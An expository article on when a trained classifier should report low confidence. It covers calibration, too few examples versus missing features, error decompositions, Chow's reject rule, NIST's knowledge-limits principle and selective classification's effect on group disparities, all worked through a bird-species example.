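# When a trained classifier should report low confidence: too few training examples and missing features

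## What a classifier's confidence means and the two reasons it can be low

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An email filter sorts messages into junk and ordinary mail, and a hospital may use a classifier to predict which patients will survive. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from a training sample of labelled examples, which are past cases whose class is already recorded. The features of a case are the recorded properties that the rule can use, such as the word counts of an email, the age of a patient or the pixel values of a photograph.

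Most classifiers give a probability with the class they name, such as "junk, 97%". That probability is the classifier's confidence, and it should be low in two largely unrelated situations. The training sample may contain too few examples like the new case to show which class is likely. Or it may contain plenty of them with the classes thoroughly mixed, because the recorded features do not tell the classes apart. More examples help only in the first situation. The second is due to a missing feature, which is a property that would help to separate the classes but that nobody recorded, that was recorded too coarsely, or that is unreadable in the case at hand.

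### When a stated probability is right

A dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, borrow the explanation that the UK's Met Office used to give: over a long run of days with such a forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them. A classifier is calibrated if the same holds at every level of confidence, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are correct. For two classes, + and −, the condition reads

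P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s, for every s,

where X stands for the features, Y for the true class and f(X) for the stated probability of +. An overconfident classifier states probabilities that are too extreme, and an underconfident one states probabilities too close to the middle. With more than two classes there are stricter and looser versions of the condition. Many authors check only the probability of the class that the classifier names, which Silva Filho and colleagues point out is a much weaker demand than getting the whole list of probabilities right.

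Checking calibration takes many cases. The same survey reprints a table from 1920 in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts look a little low. But if the true chance had been 45% on each of those days, eight or more rainy days would still have occurred about one time in three.

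Calibrated predictions can also be uninformative. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on half of all days, and so predicts a 50% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### A classifier for two species of bird

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two bird species, A and B, using only one feature, plumage colour. Its training sample contains four yellow birds, all of species A, 1,000 brown birds, 500 of each species, and no white birds. The classifier then has to estimate the probability of species A for one new bird of each colour.

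Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, if k out of n examples belong to species A, the probability to report for A is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 5/6 for the yellow bird, 501/1,002 for the brown bird and 1/2 for the white one.

Let q be the true frequency of species A among all birds of a given colour. The rule follows from assuming that, before any examples arrive, all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each example of species A then multiplies the plausibility of every candidate value by q, and each example of species B multiplies it by 1 − q. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, the distribution of plausible values of q given the sample. Its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the classifier had begun with one imaginary bird of each species. Its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain q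 remains, is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 3), where m is the posterior mean.

| Bird | Examples | Of species A | Stated probability of A | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Brown | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The classifier gives the brown bird and the white bird the same probability of being species A, 0.50. The brown birds in the sample leave little doubt that about half of all brown birds are species A, and another thousand would hardly change the estimate. For white birds, 0.50 is only the midpoint of the possible values, and ten labelled white birds, all of species B, would lower it to 0.08. A user who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether to collect more birds or measure something else about them.

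The classifier gives the yellow bird only an 83% probability of being species A, although every yellow training example belongs to that species. The posterior for the proportion of yellow birds that are species A is still wide, with about a one-in-six chance that the proportion is below 70%.

### Why four out of four is not 100%

Using the raw frequency as the classifier's confidence can overstate it when there are few examples. All four yellow birds in the training set belong to species A, so the classifier would report 100% confidence. But even if only 70% of yellow birds belong to species A, a random sample of four will all be species A 24% of the time. The classifier would then report 100% confidence for every yellow bird and misidentify three in ten.

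These errors also don't cancel out. A classifier names whichever species is more common in its sample, so chance can raise its confidence but never lower it. If two species share a colour equally and the sample contains four examples of that colour, all four belong to one species an eighth of the time, three of the four do half the time, and the sample ties the rest of the time. On average, the leading species makes up 69% of the sample, but the classifier is right only half the time. With 1,000 examples, the leading species' average share is just over 51%.

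This matters most for methods that split the training sample into small groups. A decision tree uses a series of tests on the features to sort examples into groups called leaves, and the simplest way to get a probability is to take each class's share of the training examples in a leaf. These shares drift towards 0 and 1 because the algorithm chooses the tests to make the leaves pure on those same examples, and each test makes the groups smaller. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, compared ten methods on a large data set from a 1998 data-mining contest. For decision trees, they recommended a Laplace-style correction together with a new pruning method.

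The correction they recommended, m-estimation, replaces k/n by (k + mb)/(n + m). Here b is the share of the class that one expects beforehand, and m is the weight of that expectation, counted in imaginary examples. Laplace's rule is the version with b = 1/2 and m = 2. How much the choice matters depends almost entirely on how many real examples there are:

| Expected share of species A, and its weight | Yellow (4 of 4) | Brown (500 of 1,000) | White (none) |
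|---|---|---|---|
| One half, 1 imaginary bird | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One half, 2 imaginary birds | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One tenth, 2 imaginary birds | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One tenth, 10 imaginary birds | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The brown bird's probability does not change with the prior, while the white bird's is simply the prior. The yellow bird falls between the two, and a sceptical enough prior turns "probably A" into "probably not A". The number of classes has a similar effect. With a hundred possible species and one imaginary bird of each to start, four yellow examples of species A would give a probability of 5/104, or about 5%, which most birdwatchers would find absurdly low.

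So 0.83 is right on average over many colours, not for yellow birds in particular, and only if the colours' true frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most colours each belong to a single species, four out of four deserves more than 83%, and if most colours are mixed, it deserves less. The four yellow birds can't show which is true, though other birds might. *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts* addresses this problem for rule-based classifiers. Rules that rest on few examples typically predict poorly, and their error rates tend to vary with how common the predicted class is. The paper therefore adjusts Laplace's formula by the frequency of the class among the training examples that fail at most one of the rule's conditions.

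### What a new feature does

Now suppose somebody had also noted the song of each of the 1,000 brown birds. Five hundred trill, and 490 of those belong to species A. The other 500 whistle, and only 10 of those belong to species A. Laplace's rule gives a probability of species A of 491/502, or 0.98, for a brown bird that trills and 11/502, or 0.02, for one that whistles. The classifier's confidence in its answer has risen from 50% to 98% for every brown bird with no more birds in the sample, whereas adding a million brown birds without noting their songs would have left it at 50%.

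Each group now has only 500 examples, which by itself makes the estimates less certain. Here the posterior standard deviation still falls, from 0.016 to 0.0065, because a frequency near 0 or 1 can be estimated more precisely than one near 0.5. The effect of smaller groups is easier to see with a useless feature. If someone records which side of a river each bird came from, and each side has 250 birds of each species, the stated probability stays at 0.50 while the standard deviation rises to 0.022.

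That is still small, but it multiplies as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 brown birds averages less than one example per combination, and most new brown birds would be in the same position as the yellow or the white one. Real classifiers reduce this problem by assuming that similar inputs behave alike instead of treating each combination separately, but they don't eliminate it.

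### Splitting the error

The two causes leave different marks on a classifier's record. Let Y be 1 if a bird belongs to species A and 0 if it does not. Let p(x) be the probability of species A that the classifier states for features x, and q(x) the true frequency of species A among birds with those features. A common penalty is the squared error (p − Y)², which forecasters call the Brier score. Since Y equals 1 with probability q, the average penalty for birds with the same features is

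q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

Averaging over all inputs gives

expected squared error = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − p)²].

E[q(1 − q)] is the irreducible error. It does not depend on the stated probability p, so no learning algorithm can lower it. It is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1. A missing feature raises it by leaving the classes mixed, and recording that feature lowers it. The Bayes error is a related quantity that counts wrong answers instead of squared differences. It is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the given features. For brown birds, the Bayes error is 50% using colour alone and, if the shares in the sample are the true ones, 2% using colour and song.

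The learning error is E[(q − p)²]. It is higher when there are too few training examples, because p then depends on which examples happened to be sampled. More examples bring p closer to q.

For the brown bird, the split is 0.25 of irreducible error and almost no learning error. For the white bird, it depends on the true share of each species among white birds, which the classifier has no access to. If nine in ten white birds belong to species A, the stated 0.50 carries 0.09 of irreducible error and 0.16 of learning error, which again adds up to 0.25. The total is always 0.25 because a stated probability of one half misses by one half whichever species the bird turns out to be, and the score squares that miss. Two classifiers can therefore earn identical scores when one lacks training examples and the other lacks a feature, such as the bird's song.

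A third trouble hides inside the learning error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider a feature with two equally common values, for which the true frequencies of the class are 0.9 and 0.1. A classifier that ignores the feature and states 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, as half of all cases do belong to the class. It still pays 0.16 in avoidable error for lumping unlike cases together. If c is the true frequency of the class among all the cases that receive the same stated probability, then

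E[(q − p)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − q)²],

with miscalibration in E[(p − c)²] and the cost of lumping, which the literature calls grouping loss, in E[(c − q)²]. The same terms appear in *Beyond calibration* (2022), which is about grouping loss in neural networks. A common repair, recalibration, uses fresh labelled cases to translate the stated probabilities into better ones, so that an overconfident "95%" becomes, say, "80%". As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show, it can remove miscalibration and nothing more. Grouping loss calls for a score that keeps more of the information in the features, and irreducible error for richer features or better data.

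How irreducible the irreducible error is depends on what somebody has recorded. Let π be the true frequency of species A once the song is known as well. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the identity

E[q(1 − q)] = E[(q − π)²] + E[π(1 − π)].

If 98% and 2% are the true frequencies for brown birds that trill and brown birds that whistle, the error that more examples of brown birds cannot reduce is 0.25 = 0.2304 + 0.0196. The first term, 92% of the total, is due to the missing song.

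*Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) states the same split, into an epistemic and an irreducible loss, for every proper scoring rule, a family of penalties that includes squared error. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate this split for ten invented cases in three classes. Under squared error, the total loss of 0.71 consists of 0.26 from the classifier's imperfection and 0.45 that even the best possible classifier would incur.

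They could do this calculation because they had made up the true frequencies, q. Nobody knows q for real data, which is the main practical weakness of the scheme. Researchers can estimate c by checking how often answers given with 80% confidence turn out to be right, which is why so much research goes into calibration and so little into the rest of the scheme. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using the output of a large reference model in place of q, but then the split is only as good as that model.

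### Why the low number is the one to report

A classifier that answers "50%" can seem to be shirking. Would a bolder figure not be more useful?

The usual way to test this is logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event's true frequency is 0.7. Stating 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 when the event happens and 4.61 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.39. Stating 0.7 gives a higher loss when the event happens, which is most of the time, but the average is only 0.61. Even stating 0.5, which favors neither outcome, gives an average of only 0.69.

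In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) prove that a classifier minimises its expected loss under this rule by stating the true frequency, whatever that frequency is. If a is the true frequency and s the stated one, the expected reward (the loss with its sign reversed) is a ln s + (1 − a) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to s, a/s − (1 − a)/(1 − s), is zero only where s = a, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum. A penalty with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and squared error is another example.

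Neither rule rewards overstated confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize it. Stating 0.99 instead of 0.7 adds 0.78 to the logarithmic loss but only 0.08 to the squared error, and a classifier that states 100% for a yellow bird incurs an infinite logarithmic loss the first time a yellow bird of species B turns up. Which measure is fairer depends on how much harm a confident mistake does.

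The argument applies to ignorance as well as mixture. If all values of q are equally plausible for white birds, stating 0.5 gives an average log loss of 0.69, while stating either 0.9 or 0.1 gives 1.20. Low confidence is therefore right for both the white bird and the brown bird. Users can also act on it, because a classifier whose low confidence figures are reliable can withhold its answer in such cases and pass them to a person, which is called abstention.

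Many classifiers, including neural networks, learn by minimising this same logarithmic loss, but Mucsányi and colleagues explain why this does not guarantee accurate probabilities. The proof concerns the average loss over all possible cases, whereas training minimises the loss on the cases in the sample. If the sample contains four yellow birds, all of species A, that loss is smallest when the classifier gives species A a probability of 100%. Training therefore pushes the stated probabilities towards the frequencies in the sample, which may differ from the true probabilities when there are few examples.

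### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers call the two reasons aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes aleatoric uncertainty as coming from randomness in the outcome, as in a coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader may be just as unsure about this as about the coin, but a dictionary will settle it. The white bird is a case of epistemic uncertainty and the brown bird, by colour alone, is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. The yellow bird involves some epistemic uncertainty and an unknown amount of aleatoric uncertainty. The paper also mentions the terms "ignorance", which means having no evidence for any class, and "conflict", which means having evidence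 for several. These are perhaps easier to remember.

A single probability doesn't distinguish between the two reasons for low confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin, whose chance of heads is 1/2 both when every bias is equally plausible and when the coin is known to be fair. The statistician Ronald Fisher had earlier insisted that not knowing the chances is different from knowing they are equal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also question the uniform prior itself. Someone who knows only that the edge of a cube measures between 1 and 3 centimetres might treat all lengths as equally plausible, which gives a 50% chance that the edge is under 2 centimetres. Treating all volumes between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres as equally plausible instead gives a 27% chance. Having no information therefore doesn't determine a unique prior, and the 0.50 for the white bird is partly a convention.

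A person who has to bet now on the next bird needs only the 0.50, not the reason for it. Some Bayesians, who treat every uncertainty as a probability, therefore argue that the difference between the two reasons may not matter. It does matter for a bet on two birds. The chance that the next two brown birds both belong to species A is about 1/4, while for two white birds the uniform prior makes it 1/3, because learning the first white bird's species would change the odds for the second. The difference also matters when the decision-maker can refuse, delay or look for more information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that confusing the two reasons leads to waste, because someone who collects new examples wherever confidence is lowest may spend the whole budget on cases like the brown birds.

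Aleatoric uncertainty very often comes from a feature that was lost before it reached the classifier, although the word suggests dice. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a handwritten number so badly obscured that it could be 41 or 11. The missing strokes would have shown which number the writer meant. Without them, even unlimited training examples would only show the same smudge, sometimes labelled 41 and sometimes 11. In other cases, no feature has been lost. A photograph of a desk may also show a monitor and a coffee mug, and if the data set allows only one label per picture, there is no single right label.

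Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which shrinks as examples accumulate, and model uncertainty, which arises when the true pattern may lie outside the family of rules that the algorithm can choose from. If species A consists of the middle-sized birds, and the algorithm can only learn rules of the form "the larger, the more likely", then no number of birds will bring p to q. A more flexible family of rules removes most of this problem but requires more examples. Mucsányi and colleagues set model uncertainty aside by assuming that the family contains the true pattern, and they note that most methods for measuring uncertainty assume this too.

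Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted along one feature and separate completely when a second is added. The second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty in the overlap. In their view this does not contradict the definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, because adding a feature changes the task. Uncertainty can be called reducible or irreducible only once the features, the classes, the family of rules and the population of cases are all fixed. In general, they say, adding a feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, since a rule with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. Researchers dispute how far anyone can measure the two kinds separately in a working system, but this part of the theory is simple arithmetic. In the bird example, the error on brown birds was irreducible for a classifier that had only their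 colour, but recording their song as well would have avoided most of it.

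## The bird classifier in NIST's knowledge limits principle: when to withhold an answer

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses a bird classifier as its example. Under its first three principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should match how the system reached the output. The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, concerns whether the system should produce an output at all. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

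Phillips and colleagues write that if a user submits a picture of an apple, the system should reply that it could not find a bird. They add that if the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system might reply that it found a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify it. The second refusal depends on an "internal confidence threshold". The report doesn't give a value for this threshold or a way to choose one.

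Like the white bird in the previous section, the apple resembles nothing in the training sample, but unlike the white bird, it belongs to neither species A nor species B. A classifier whose species probabilities must add up to 100% has to divide that 100% among birds even when the picture shows an apple, and it might well label a red apple "cardinal" with high confidence. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made the general point in a public comment on NIST's draft that a typical classifier is built on the implicit assumption that every input belongs to one of its training classes. The system therefore can't rely on low confidence to catch the apple and needs a separate check that the picture shows a bird.

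The blurry photograph has a missing feature, because the markings that identify the species are unreadable. Even if the training set has thousands of sharp pictures of that species, the remedy is to take another photograph. Boggs (2020), commenting for the contractor Leidos, objected that this was an "information limit" and not a limit of the system's knowledge. His example of a knowledge limit was a clear picture of a bird species that the system had never learned. That case is harder than either of NIST's, because the picture would pass checks for birds and for sharpness, but the right species would not be among those the classifier can name. Boggs wanted NIST to add a third category, but the final report has only two.

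Neither of NIST's examples covers the yellow bird, for which the classifier has only four training examples, or the brown bird, whose song nobody recorded. The confidence threshold has to flag both birds as uncertain. Even then, the reply about image quality would be wrong for the brown bird, because a sharper photograph would show the same brown plumage.

The August 2020 draft of the principle, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020), allowed a system to operate under the conditions it was designed for "or" when it was sufficiently confident. Read literally, that lets a bird classifier name the species of an apple if it is confident, and name the species of a blurry bird even when it is not confident, because it was designed for birds. The final report replaced "or" with "and", which rules out both.

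Phillips and colleagues review ways of evaluating explanations but not knowledge limits, because they knew of little work on evaluating knowledge limits. The Future of Life Institute had told NIST that relevant research existed under other names, such as uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data). Some of the oldest research of this kind provides the threshold that the principle lacks.

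### Where to put the threshold

Chow (1957) treated character recognition by machines as a problem of risk, with weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. Chow returned to the subject in 1970, and engineers now call the resulting rule Chow's rule.

Suppose that a wrong answer costs e, that abstaining costs r, and that a right answer costs nothing. If all mistakes are equally expensive, the best answer to give is the most probable class. Let p be the probability of that class. Answering then costs e(1 − p) on average, while abstaining costs r whatever the truth is. Answering is no more expensive than abstaining when

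e(1 − p) ≤ r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − r/e.

The classifier should answer only if its highest class probability is at least 1 − d, where d = r/e is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. If a wrong species name has a loss of 10 and asking an ornithologist has a loss of 1, then d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. With two classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more.

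The table applies the threshold of 0.9 to the birds from the previous section.

| Bird | Highest probability | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, raw frequency | 1.00 | 0 | Answer |
| Yellow, Laplace's rule | 0.83 | 1.67 | Ask |
| Brown, colour only | 0.50 | 5 | Ask |
| Brown, trills | 0.98 | 0.22 | Answer |
| White | 0.50 | 5 | Ask |

Chow's rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. The yellow bird passes on its raw frequency but fails on the corrected one. If only 70% of yellow birds belong to species A, naming that species every time incurs an average penalty of 3 per bird, compared with 1 for asking. The correction doesn't guarantee the right decision either, because the result depends on how many imaginary birds it adds. With one instead of Laplace's two, the yellow bird's probability is exactly 0.90 and it passes.

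*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the class probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage for this method in classifying remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds make sense if the errors differ between classes, because a class whose probabilities run too high can have a higher threshold. But choosing the thresholds requires labelled examples, which are scarce for the yellow bird.

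Separate thresholds can also be right when the probabilities are perfect. Suppose that species A is protected and that mistaking it for B carries a penalty of 50, while the opposite mistake still carries a penalty of 10. The classifier should then answer A at 90% or above, but B only at 98% or above. At 98%, the expected penalty for answering B is 2% of 50, which equals the penalty for asking.

Chow's rule applies to one case at a time, so it treats the white bird and the brown bird alike. Over many cases the two differ considerably, if the ornithologist's answers are added to the training sample. If white birds all belong to one species, eight referrals are enough to raise Laplace's estimate to 9/10, and the classifier can name the ninth white bird. It would keep referring brown birds indefinitely unless their song was recorded. Recording it would lower the expected cost per bird from 1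 to about 0.2, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 0.8 per bird.

### Whom the classifier asks

The referral cost is 1 only if the ornithologist is always right. If the ornithologist errs with probability h, and those errors also cost 10, then referral costs 1 + 10h and the threshold falls to 0.9 − h. If the ornithologist is wrong one time in ten, the threshold is 0.8, and the classifier should name the yellow bird at 83% instead of referring it.

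The information available to the expert matters even more. An ornithologist who is told only that a bird is brown will be wrong half the time, like the classifier, so the expected loss is 6 for a referral and 5 for a guess. Referring a case with a missing feature helps only if the expert can recover the feature, for instance by listening to the bird, or knows something else that the classifier does not. The expert may do no better than the classifier if the photograph is blurry and no one can take another.

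An expert should also know when to withhold an answer. The psychological evidence that Phillips and colleagues review is mixed on how well people judge this. Most people misjudge their own ability relative to others, a finding known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and people, including experts, generally predict their own accuracy poorly. In a study of face perception, participants' estimates of their accuracy were unreliable but fell as the task became harder.

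People judge their particular decisions better than their general ability. They often know they have made an error before anybody tells them. An eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if questioning has not contaminated the memory and not too much time has passed, although many studies that ignored those conditions found only a weak relation. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people can judge whether a given decision is right better than chance. Asking an ornithologist "how sure are you about this bird?" is therefore probably more useful than asking "how good are you at identifying birds?"

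### Confident mistakes about some groups

Elsewhere in its comment, the Future of Life Institute describes a classifier trained to recognise cardinals. All its pictures of cardinals are low-resolution and from summer, while its pictures of some similar species are higher-resolution and from winter. The system identifies a cardinal in winter as one of the similar species. The Institute used the example to argue that developers should publish information about their training data, but it is also a problem for any confidence threshold.

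If the sample contains 1,000 winter pictures, all of the other species, Laplace's rule gives that species a probability of 1,001/1,002 for the next winter picture, far above 0.9. The rule corrects for chance in drawing a small sample, but not for a photographer who photographed cardinals only in summer. The classifier's confidence therefore doesn't reflect its lack of examples of cardinals in winter.

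Jones, Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect of abstention in such situations in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They used five data sets, each with a misleading clue, which is a property that usually accompanies one class but doesn't define it. In one set, 11,788 bird photographs had to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds, and the clue was whether the background was water or land. In another, 156,848 chest X-rays had to be checked for fluid around the lung, and the clue was a support device, such as the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The other three sets covered hair colour in portraits, toxic comments, and whether one sentence follows from another.

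The researchers trained ordinary neural networks for high average accuracy, without telling them about the groups. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded accuracy for each combination of class and clue. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets. The group with the lowest accuracy to begin with fared differently:

- On the sentence pairs, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system declined to answer half of all cases. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.
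- On the birds, the X-rays and the comments, its accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On the portraits it fell, because the network was more often wrong about this group when it was more confident.

A widening gap could result from arithmetic alone, so Jones and colleagues also built a comparison that kept the number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spread them over the cases at random, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially better under this random allocation than under the real classifiers. A second way of computing confidence, which repeats the prediction with parts of the network switched off at random, gave similar results.

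The explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For two classes, confidence is half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to its answer. This confidence is 0 at 50% and 1 at about 88%. A threshold of 1 removes all cases with margins between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right about 84% of the time in this group, and the threshold raises accuracy to 96% on the remaining cases. Suppose a second group has the same spread but a mean of −0.25. The classifier is right about 40% of the time in this group. The threshold removes two thirds of the group's cases, including most of the right answers, and accuracy on the rest falls to 32%.

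Jones and colleagues prove a general version. When the margins are distributed symmetrically, whether accuracy steadily rises or falls with the threshold depends only on the accuracy without abstention and on a condition on the curve's shape, which the bell curve meets. Real margins are less regular, as the mixed results for three of the data sets show.

The X-rays are the most worrying of the five. A network that has learned to look for devices tends to miss patients who have fluid around the lung but no tube or other device. These are also patients doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated. If a hospital let such a system answer only when confident, the system's average accuracy would improve, and the hospital might never notice that it was missing these patients.

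As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues also tested networks trained with group labels to reach similar accuracy in every group. Abstention improved these networks' accuracy for all groups. But this method requires someone to identify the relevant groups in advance and label them. For the cardinals, someone would have to notice that season matters, and might then simply collect photographs of cardinals in the snow instead.

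### Withholding the answer or reporting the uncertainty

In another public comment on the draft, Hyatt (2020) questioned whether a system should withhold its answer when its confidence is low. He imagined a classifier that gives 50% to class A, 25% to class B, 5% each to the next five classes and less than 1% to anything else. He argued that such an output can be more useful than none if the stated uncertainty is a good estimate of the true uncertainty. He proposed letting a system either answer only when sufficiently confident or supply a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. In his version of the blurry photograph example, the system would reply that the picture certainly shows a bird, list the species that its colouring suggests, with their probabilities, and rule out the others.

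Chow's rule supports Hyatt here, because the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and that differs between users. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would withhold its answer in his example. A hobbyist for whom a wrong name is only one and a half times as bad as looking the bird up needs a threshold of just one third, and would accept the 50% answer. Someone who only wants to rule out a protected species may already have enough information if the classifier gives that species less than 1%. A built-in threshold applies the same trade-off to all of them. An ornithologist who receives the case would also rather start with two species that cover 75% of the probability than with nothing.

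NIST did not adopt the proposal. Phillips and colleagues say that withholding unreliable answers prevents misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs. This reason is strongest where a machine acts on the output directly or a user will read only the name at the top of the list. Hyatt accepted that some uses call for a yes or no with high certainty. His proviso about calibration is also hard to meet. For the winter cardinal, a list of probabilities would give a high probability to the wrong species, but a threshold would do no better because it uses the same numbers. If the probabilities are sound and a person will read them, it seems better to report them by default, while still not naming a single species when its probability is below the threshold.

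The Future of Life Institute thought a probability alone did not satisfy the principle, because it combines several kinds of uncertainty into one number. The white and brown birds, for example, both get 50%. The Institute called Knowledge Limits perhaps the most important of NIST's four principles, and wanted systems to tell users what kind of uncertainty an answer had and how large it was.

NIST's own reply for the blurry bird gives the reason for the refusal, which suggests taking another picture. Similar replies are easy to write for the other birds. From "Probably species A, but I have seen only four yellow birds", the user can tell that more yellow birds would help, and from "brown birds are evenly split between A and B", that it would help to listen for the song. Phillips and colleagues note that describing a system's limits can reveal its inner workings. A larger difficulty is that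 an image classifier can't count matching examples the way a classifier that uses only colour can, because hardly any two photographs match pixel for pixel.

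## Income and hospital mortality: whether to collect more people or more measurements

Income records and hospital notes pose the same difficulty as photographs, because they have so many features that hardly any two people match, often hundreds or thousands. A developer can still find out what limits a classifier by training it on increasingly large samples and checking whether its errors keep falling. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) turned this check into a method for finding why a classifier is wrong more often about some groups of people than others. Most earlier work on this problem adjusted the model, which often made it less accurate. Chen and colleagues argued that developers should first ask whether they need more people in the training sample or more measurements of each person.

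### Noise, bias and variance

The method splits a group's error rate into three parts. The main prediction for a person with given features is the majority vote of many classifiers, each trained on a separate sample of the same size. The optimal prediction is the class that is actually more common among people with those features.

- Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong. Its average over a group is that group's Bayes error, and the remedy is to measure something else about the people in it.
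- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 if it does not. It arises when the model class is too rigid for the true pattern, which is the model uncertainty described earlier, and the remedy is a more flexible model.
- Variance is how often a single classifier departs from the main prediction. It is high when the sample contains few people from the group and the model is flexible enough to follow accidents of the sample. The remedy is more examples.

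Noise corresponds to the irreducible error in the earlier squared-error decomposition, and bias and variance together correspond to the learning error.

When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the noise, bias and variance don't add up to the error rate. Suppose that 70% of yellow birds belong to species A and the rest to species B, and that a classifier names whichever species is more common among three yellow birds in its training sample. The noise is 30%. Species A has the majority in 78.4% of such samples, so the main prediction is right, the bias is zero and the variance is 21.6%. These sum to about 52%, but the error rate is 0.784 × 0.3 + 0.216 × 0.7, or 39%, because a classifier that names species B is still right about the birds that belong to B. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the noise by 2s − 1, where s is the share of training samples that lead to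 the optimal prediction. Here that gives 0.568 × 0.3 + 0.216, which is again 39%. When the main prediction is wrong, they subtract the variance, because a classifier that departs from it is right.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. It follows that if the noise differs, no model can have the same expected error for both groups unless it is given more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier (the paper's Proposition 1). This is because the best possible classifier has no bias or variance to offset the difference in noise.

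Suppose the Bayes error is 15% for men and 5% for women. A developer who wants equal error rates can either measure more about the men or raise the women's error rate to 15%. Some published methods raise it by randomising some of the predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable for tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. Randomising also doesn't make predictions about the men more accurate, so the classifier should still be less confident about them.

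### The learning curve and its floor

A learning curve plots the error rate against the number of training examples, n. For many algorithms it approximately follows

error = a × n^(−b) + c.

The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, at a rate set by the exponent b. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited examples of the same kind. It consists of the Bayes error and any bias that more examples do not remove.

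Researchers had fitted such curves for years. In *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*, Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018) wanted to use them as an early warning for companies whose staff label training examples by hand. They write that in visual inspection of products or medical images, the classifier often needs the machine's settings or the patient's history as well as the image. If nobody recorded this information at the time, all the labelling has been wasted.

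The table shows two invented groups of patients. The error is 0.10 + 2/√n for the first group and 0.18 + 0.4/√n for the second, where n is the number of examples from that group.

| Examples from the group | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 19% |
| 6,400 | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| 25,600 | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 18% |

With 400 examples from each group, a calibrated classifier would have an average confidence of 80% in both. Half of the first group's error comes from having too few examples. In the second group, nine tenths of the error would remain no matter how many patients were added, so the money is better spent on another measurement or, if the floor is due to bias, on a different model. Smith and colleagues point out that noise and bias can't be told apart from a single classifier's curve. But noise doesn't depend on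 the model, so if a second model has a lower floor, part of the first model's floor was due to bias.

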